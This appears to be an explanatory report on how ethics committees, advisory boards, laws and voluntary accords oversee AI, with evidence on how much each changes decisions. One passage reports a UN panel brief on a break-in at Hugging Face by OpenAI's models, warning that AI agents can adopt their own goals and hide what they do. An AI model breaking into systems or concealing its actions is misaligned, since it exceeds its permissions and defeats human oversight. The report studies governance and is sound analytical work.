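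| Chatbot for non-emergency calls | Wanted callers to know that they were not talking to a person | The police made this change and put the chatbot into use |
| Estimating the risk from stalkers | Worried about its accuracy | The committee asked to see it again after more development |

The violence model is the best example of a dropped project. At best, 38% of the people it flagged went on to commit such an offence. The developers also found a coding error that made the model perform even worse than they had thought. They might have abandoned it for that reason alone, but the committee had already been objecting to its accuracy.

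A police representative said that removing the stop-and-search records reduced the risk of discrimination without making the model less accurate.

Committee members can misremember how much influence they had. One recalled that the committee had got the lab to use data only on people who had been charged, not on suspects. But the minutes and briefing papers suggest that the model had never included people who were only suspects. The lab proposed adding data on suspects in 2022, and the committee was still discussing the proposal in June 2024.

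The committee also seems to have missed a drop in the same model's precision, since the minutes record no comment from it on the change. When the lab checked the model over several months in 2021 and 2022, its accuracy was 92%, but its precision, the share of people it flagged who went on to commit the most harmful crimes, was only 38%. Accuracy was high because few offenders commit such crimes and the model correctly cleared most of the rest. At the rates the lab reported, a group of 1,000 offenders would include about 54 who did. The model would flag about 107 people, about 41 of them correctly, and would correctly clear about 880.

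Projects also did not routinely come back to the committee once the police were using them. One member thought it unlikely that any had gone ahead without the committee's knowledge, but was not certain.

Some of the most persuasive evidence that the committee matters comes from a police representative who thought it had too much influence. They complained that finished tools sat unused while the police waited for the committee's permission, which they did not need. Another representative couldn't think of a recommendation they had ignored. People at the lab also told colleagues they weren't prepared to defend certain proposals before the committee, so it probably prevented some weak projects that never appeared in its minutes.

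West Midlands Police says it was using four machine learning models in December 2025. The committee has reviewed far more projects than that, but the difference doesn't show how many it rejected, because many of the projects were one-off studies that were never meant to become tools.

Griff Ferris of the campaign group Fair Trials told Kayser-Bril that he expected the police's goodwill to disappear in a real conflict, because the committee has no legal basis. The committee also relied on a few supporters in office, including Tom McNeil, an adviser to the commissioner and later his assistant, who had written its terms of reference and championed it. By March 2024 the chair had to ask whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024).

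The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024) records that McNeil had left by June. The chief executive of the commissioner's office took over as its senior representative on the committee. It helped that the office had survived, after a court case stopped its planned merger with the regional mayor's office.

### Two boards that governments closed

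The British government launched its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in June 2018. Its advisory board was supposed to find gaps in how Britain governed data and AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. The centre also worked on a standard for public bodies to publish information about the algorithms they use, which is close to what New York's task force had wanted from the city.

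The board closed on September 9, 2023, two months before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The government made no public announcement, but said it would consult a pool of outside experts instead of the board. The board had worked on current uses of AI, such as predicting welfare fraud, but critics told The Record that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was by then giving more attention to catastrophic risks. Later that month, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation said in a farewell post, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), that the board had played "an important role".

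A change in ministers' priorities is the more likely explanation for the board's closure. A change of government can't explain it, because the Conservatives had created the board and were still in power when it closed.

The rest of the centre lasted slightly longer. In February 2024 the Conservative government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In January 2025, six months after Labour took office, the government split up the unit and moved its staff and work to other teams, including one responsible for AI opportunities. It also promised a new advisory panel on responsible AI, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025).

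The US board did not last as long. The Biden administration set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. That November, after consulting the board, the department published voluntary recommendations for AI developers and infrastructure operators.

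On January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. In a letter seen by Reuters, the acting secretary wrote of "eliminating the misuse of resources". A spokesperson said the department would not tolerate committees whose agendas undermined national security or the president's plans, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. In March the department formally abolished the AI board and several other committees, including one on science and technology (*Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees*, 2025).

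There is no sign that the administration objected to the AI board's advice. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that every president has the right to choose advisers, but called the dismissals shortsighted because nobody was ready to replace them. The board had existed for less than nine months. It had helped with one document, but the department had hardly any time to find out whether companies would follow it.

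### The United Nations panel

A body that answers to many governments should be harder for any one of them to close. The UN General Assembly established one such body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts come from all regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel assesses evidence for governments but does not tell them which policies to adopt.

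The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on July 1, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Europe's bans took effect only after a long delay, which makes this a practical concern.

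Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticized the report as too cautious about who is responsible, arguing that its definition of AI left out the people who design and train the systems. He thought the panel had left them out to appear neutral, and that governments would copy the omission into their policies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the underlying difficulty that governments want assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed.

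The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was blunter in September, when it published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The brief came out only about two months after the incident, as world leaders were gathering in New York.

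By early December 2026, no state was publicly known to have changed a law or its own use of AI because of the panel. The panel had published its first report only five months earlier, so this is weak evidence about its eventual influence. That influence will also be hard to trace. For example, governments that respond to the Hugging Face break-in may cite the panel's brief, but they had already read about the break-in in the news.

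## Does review change more when it is required by law or its decisions bind?

Organisations can ignore most of the boards and advisers that check on AI, so critics often want the law to require review, or want reviewers' decisions to be binding. Some reviews are already required or binding. US medical researchers have needed a committee's approval for about fifty years, Meta has agreed to obey an outside board's rulings on individual posts, and China requires some organisations that work on AI to have ethics committees. Knowing how well companies keep promises that nobody can enforce helps show what compulsion adds.

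### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangers and protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

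The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored well on promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16, for example, described what their models could do. They scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

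A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest. A company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights, for example. Otherwise, the scoring was generous. Companies got credit for a helpful step even if they also did things that worked against the commitment, and many got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images because they didn't make any.

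The scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare the signers with other companies or with their own earlier conduct. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### Committees that can refuse a study

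Research ethics committees have much stronger powers, and they exist because of scandals. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began recording the course of untreated syphilis among African American men in Tuskegee, Alabama. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men until an Associated Press article exposed the study in 1972. In 1974 Congress required institutions applying for federal health money for research on people to set up review boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) traces the ethical rules for such research back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners.

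Under US federal regulations, a board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. It can also stop a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has refused, according to eCFR's *Review by institution*.

Boards rarely use their power to refuse. *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a summary of older research by the US National Academies, describes a hospital board that considered 168 new studies in a year and refused none. It sent 13 back to the researchers, who revised nine, which the board then approved, and dropped the other four.

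A board that rarely refuses projects can still do a lot of good by demanding changes. In a survey covering studies from 1974 and 1975, boards changed half of the projects or asked for more information about them. They mostly changed the consent forms, which tell participants what they are agreeing to. But the revised forms were on average no more readable or complete than the old ones.

Later research also found that boards were preoccupied with forms. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study of 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions. Boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of the reviews, but in half of all the reviews they did not compare the proposed research's risks with its benefits.

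Boards also disagree with one another. In a 1982 experiment, 22 university boards judged the same three proposals, all with serious ethical problems and flawed designs. Their verdicts varied, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. In a test reported in 2009, GAO invented a medical device and sent a proposal to test it to three independent boards, which have no ties to the institutions doing the research. One board approved the proposal and later closed.

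It is hard to say whether research ethics boards protect anyone. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) collected 198 studies of research ethics review. None was a controlled trial, and only seven examined the experience of research participants. Most looked at administration, such as how long a review took, and none defined what an effective board would achieve.

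Two US federal agencies oversee about 2,300 boards, and GAO found in 2023 that neither had assessed how well the boards protect people. One of the agencies aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. The agencies have since asked experts how to measure effectiveness but have not adopted a new measure.

A controlled trial would be difficult, because researchers would have to let some risky studies go ahead without review. Boards probably prevent the worst abuses, because doctors who wanted to withhold a standard cure from hundreds of men would now have to explain the plan to a committee with at least one member from outside the sciences. But this argument rests on common sense, and it is little help in judging whether boards improve the ordinary studies they mostly review.

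Research ethics boards do not review most AI research. Under US rules, they protect the people taking part in a study and should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. A team that trains a surveillance system on existing data may therefore need no approval, even if the system later harms the people it watches.

### Stanford's condition for grant money

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works for researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute:

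1. With their proposal, they submit a statement of the risks to society and what they will do about them.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits.
3. At least two panel members from different fields read each of these proposals. The panel has included philosophers, doctors, historians and computer scientists.
4. The panel either accepts the plan or asks the researchers to respond to its concerns.
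5. The panel sends the institute a recommendation, and the institute releases the money only after the review is complete.

The institute can reject the panel's recommendation, but researchers must go through the review. That is still a lot more than most AI researchers face, and it includes people who would never have volunteered for an ethics discussion.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. In one case it worried that AI tutors might replace teachers, and the researchers agreed to design their system for use with a teacher in the room.

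Other changes were weaker. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work had been vague about how it would keep employers from using them for surveillance. After a meeting, the researchers promised to explain the privacy features in all their papers. That might influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer from misusing the technology.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and heard from 23. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The share for all 35 projects could range from about 38%, if the review influenced none of the projects whose leaders didn't answer, to about 72%, if it influenced all of them.

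Self-reports may exaggerate the effect, because people who have just spent time on a review may not want to call it useless. They may also already have been planning the same change. Bernstein and colleagues note that they didn't measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few researchers had applied for the grant partly because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues also ran the programme they were evaluating, though researchers from outside it did the interviews.

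The review has continued to grow, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, which someone could also use to poison people. The panel thought the team's precautions were too weak, and the researchers consulted policymakers and other scientists before returning for more advice. This was more than the rules required, which suggests that compulsory review can sometimes lead researchers to do more than comply.

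Stanford can require all this because academics need the funding. A company developing AI with its own money has no outside funder to impose the same condition, although its investors could try.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Some decisions of Meta's Oversight Board bind the company, and the rest are advice. Users can appeal to the board if they disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up. The board picks a few of these cases, and Meta has agreed to carry out the rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject.

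In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board reviewed a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up. The board issued a binding order to remove it and a nonbinding recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

The board's September 2026 ruling on deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) also combined a binding order with advice. The board ordered Facebook to remove two deepfakes, one imitating a Scottish councillor and the other a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta had decided to leave up the video imitating the councillor, which the board found contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s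 Immigration Views*). The board can only advise on how Meta finds and labels deepfakes. Changing that could cost Meta a good deal, whereas removing two videos costs almost nothing.

Meta follows much of its Oversight Board's advice. In December 2025 the board reported that the company had implemented 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. In one early change, Meta began telling users which rule they had broken when it removed a post. But the 75% figure gives a clearer notification the same weight as a major policy change, and the board was assessing its own influence. The figure would be more informative alongside an independent estimate of what each change had cost Meta.

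In January 2025 Meta made its largest policy changes in years. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosened its rules on hateful speech and cut back its automatic searches for less serious violations. The Oversight Board had no vote on them. That April it criticised the changes as hasty and recommended that Meta assess their effects on human rights.

Although the board can overturn Meta's decision on one hateful post, Meta can still rewrite the rule that applies to millions of them. To raise a broader problem, the board depends on publicity, much as Axon's advisers did. In October 2026, for example, its co-chairs issued a public statement about Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board (2026)).

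Binding rulings have still changed what Meta does. The company has restored posts it wrongly removed, and it has accepted rulings it disagreed with for more than five years. Meta could agree to this arrangement because it knew roughly how much it was giving up.

### China's compulsory committees

China has required ethics committees for some AI work since December 2023, when its Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review took effect. The science ministry and nine other government bodies issued the measures that year. Universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies that work in fields such as medicine or AI must set up a committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive matters.

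Each committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. It can approve a project, require changes or refuse it. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where health or safety is at risk.

Organisations must register their committees on a national platform and submit annual reports. Government departments supervise them and can punish an organisation that skips the review or forges an approval.

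These rules go further than anything American companies have to do, but it is hard to find out what they have changed. They call for review procedures to be public but don't require individual decisions to be. There is no well-documented public case in which a Chinese company's committee refused an AI project. The committees may have stopped some projects privately, or they may approve nearly everything, as the American hospital board did. The rules also allow most members to be employees of the organisation whose projects they review, which gives managers some of the influence they have over voluntary committees.

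The Chinese government wants to control public debate as well as protect people from harmful technology, and a rule about algorithms that mobilise opinion could serve either purpose. A committee's refusal to approve such an algorithm would therefore be a consequential decision, but it would not necessarily leave the public better off.

### Laws that hold companies to their own rules

Unlike China, California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to write their own safety rules and follow them.

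California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained very large models. Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it ensures that its staff follow the framework. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework. The companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not punish employees who warn the authorities of certain dangers.

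SB 53 can make an internal committee stronger without giving it new powers. If a company's framework promises that a safety committee will review every frontier model before release, a chief executive who skips the review breaks company policy. Under SB 53, the company could also have to pay a penalty, and an employee who knew about the skipped review could report it to the state with some legal protection.

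SB 53's weakness is that the company writes the rules. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so the law may encourage vagueness. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law doesn't forbid such changes.

The document that contains a promise also matters. OpenAI wrote a separate framework to comply with the Californian and European rules, but its release decisions still follow the older Preparedness Framework. A promise found only in the older document may be harder for the state to enforce.

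The EU's AI Act puts more limits on what companies can decide for themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, follow it and report on their models to the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

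The European Commission can demand documents and test models itself. Unlike any American or British testing institute, it can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market if the risk is serious enough.

| | Who writes the safety framework | Who can enforce it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
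| EU's AI Act | The company, within legal requirements | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the Californian fine alone would not deter it from releasing a valuable model. But a lawsuit there could also embarrass the company and reveal internal documents, which might worry its managers more than the money. The European fine for the same company could reach $1.5 billion.

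The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it will use its powers against a large American company.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by boards of directors, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

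The promises had no dates at first. On December 3, the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on a timetable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

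This timetable corrects one fault that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which were often too vague to check. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to find out what the auditor was allowed to see and whether the company delayed or changed a model because of the audit.

The companies are to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to measure the company against. If a company both chooses and pays its auditor, it can replace one it finds too strict. Making the auditor formally independent may not be enough, because the board that approved GAO's fictitious medical device was also independent of the researchers.

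*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that nobody can fine a company for missing the dates. The government can still apply pressure as a buyer of AI systems and through export controls, which it used in June 2026 to interrupt the availability of Claude Fable 5. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could in principle act against a company that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit, but a company that openly abandoned its audit might break no law.

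The Accord is voluntary, but the administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This gives the companies a reason to keep their promises for now, since failing to would strengthen the case for regulation. But they also have a reason to make the first standards easy to meet, in case those standards become law.

### When compulsion backfires

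Compulsory review reaches everyone, and nobody can ignore the result. But reviewers may do worse work when they have to review everything.

A hypothetical company starts 100 projects a year that each have a serious flaw. When review is voluntary, teams submit 40 of these projects, reviewers spot the flaw in 20, and the teams fix 12. When review is compulsory and binding, reviewers see all 100, and teams must fix every flaw the reviewers find. If the reviewers still spot half of the flaws, the company fixes 50. If paperwork overwhelms them and they spot only one flaw in ten, it fixes 10, fewer than the 12 fixed under voluntary review.

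Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that for some researchers ethics has become a "tick box" exercise for getting past the research ethics committee. They want somebody to review studies afterwards as well, when it is clearer what went wrong. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, partly blame regulators, because regulation tends to reward committees for following the correct procedures. Inspections don't solve this if inspectors only check whether committees followed those procedures.

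Review boards can also lack expertise, and this problem is likely to be worse in AI than in medicine. In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), some researchers who study computer networks said ethics boards were slow, and one said most boards didn't have the knowledge to check this kind of work. Another had never seen a board "take a strong stance on ethics". A law requiring every AI company to have a committee within a year couldn't produce enough people who understand both the models and the harm they might do.

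This doesn't mean that advice works better than binding power. Advisers also overlook things, and companies have ignored them on critical decisions. OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, is known to have formally requested two delays, and few advisory boards have a comparable record. But what a binding power covers, and who decides whether a case falls under it, can matter as much as its strength. A committee may never see a project it would have refused if the researcher gets to decide that it doesn't involve human subjects, or a manager gets to decide that a safety question is a commercial one.

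Committees required by law, such as China's, could at least publish how many projects they approved, changed and refused, without naming the projects. The Oversight Board already publishes its rulings.
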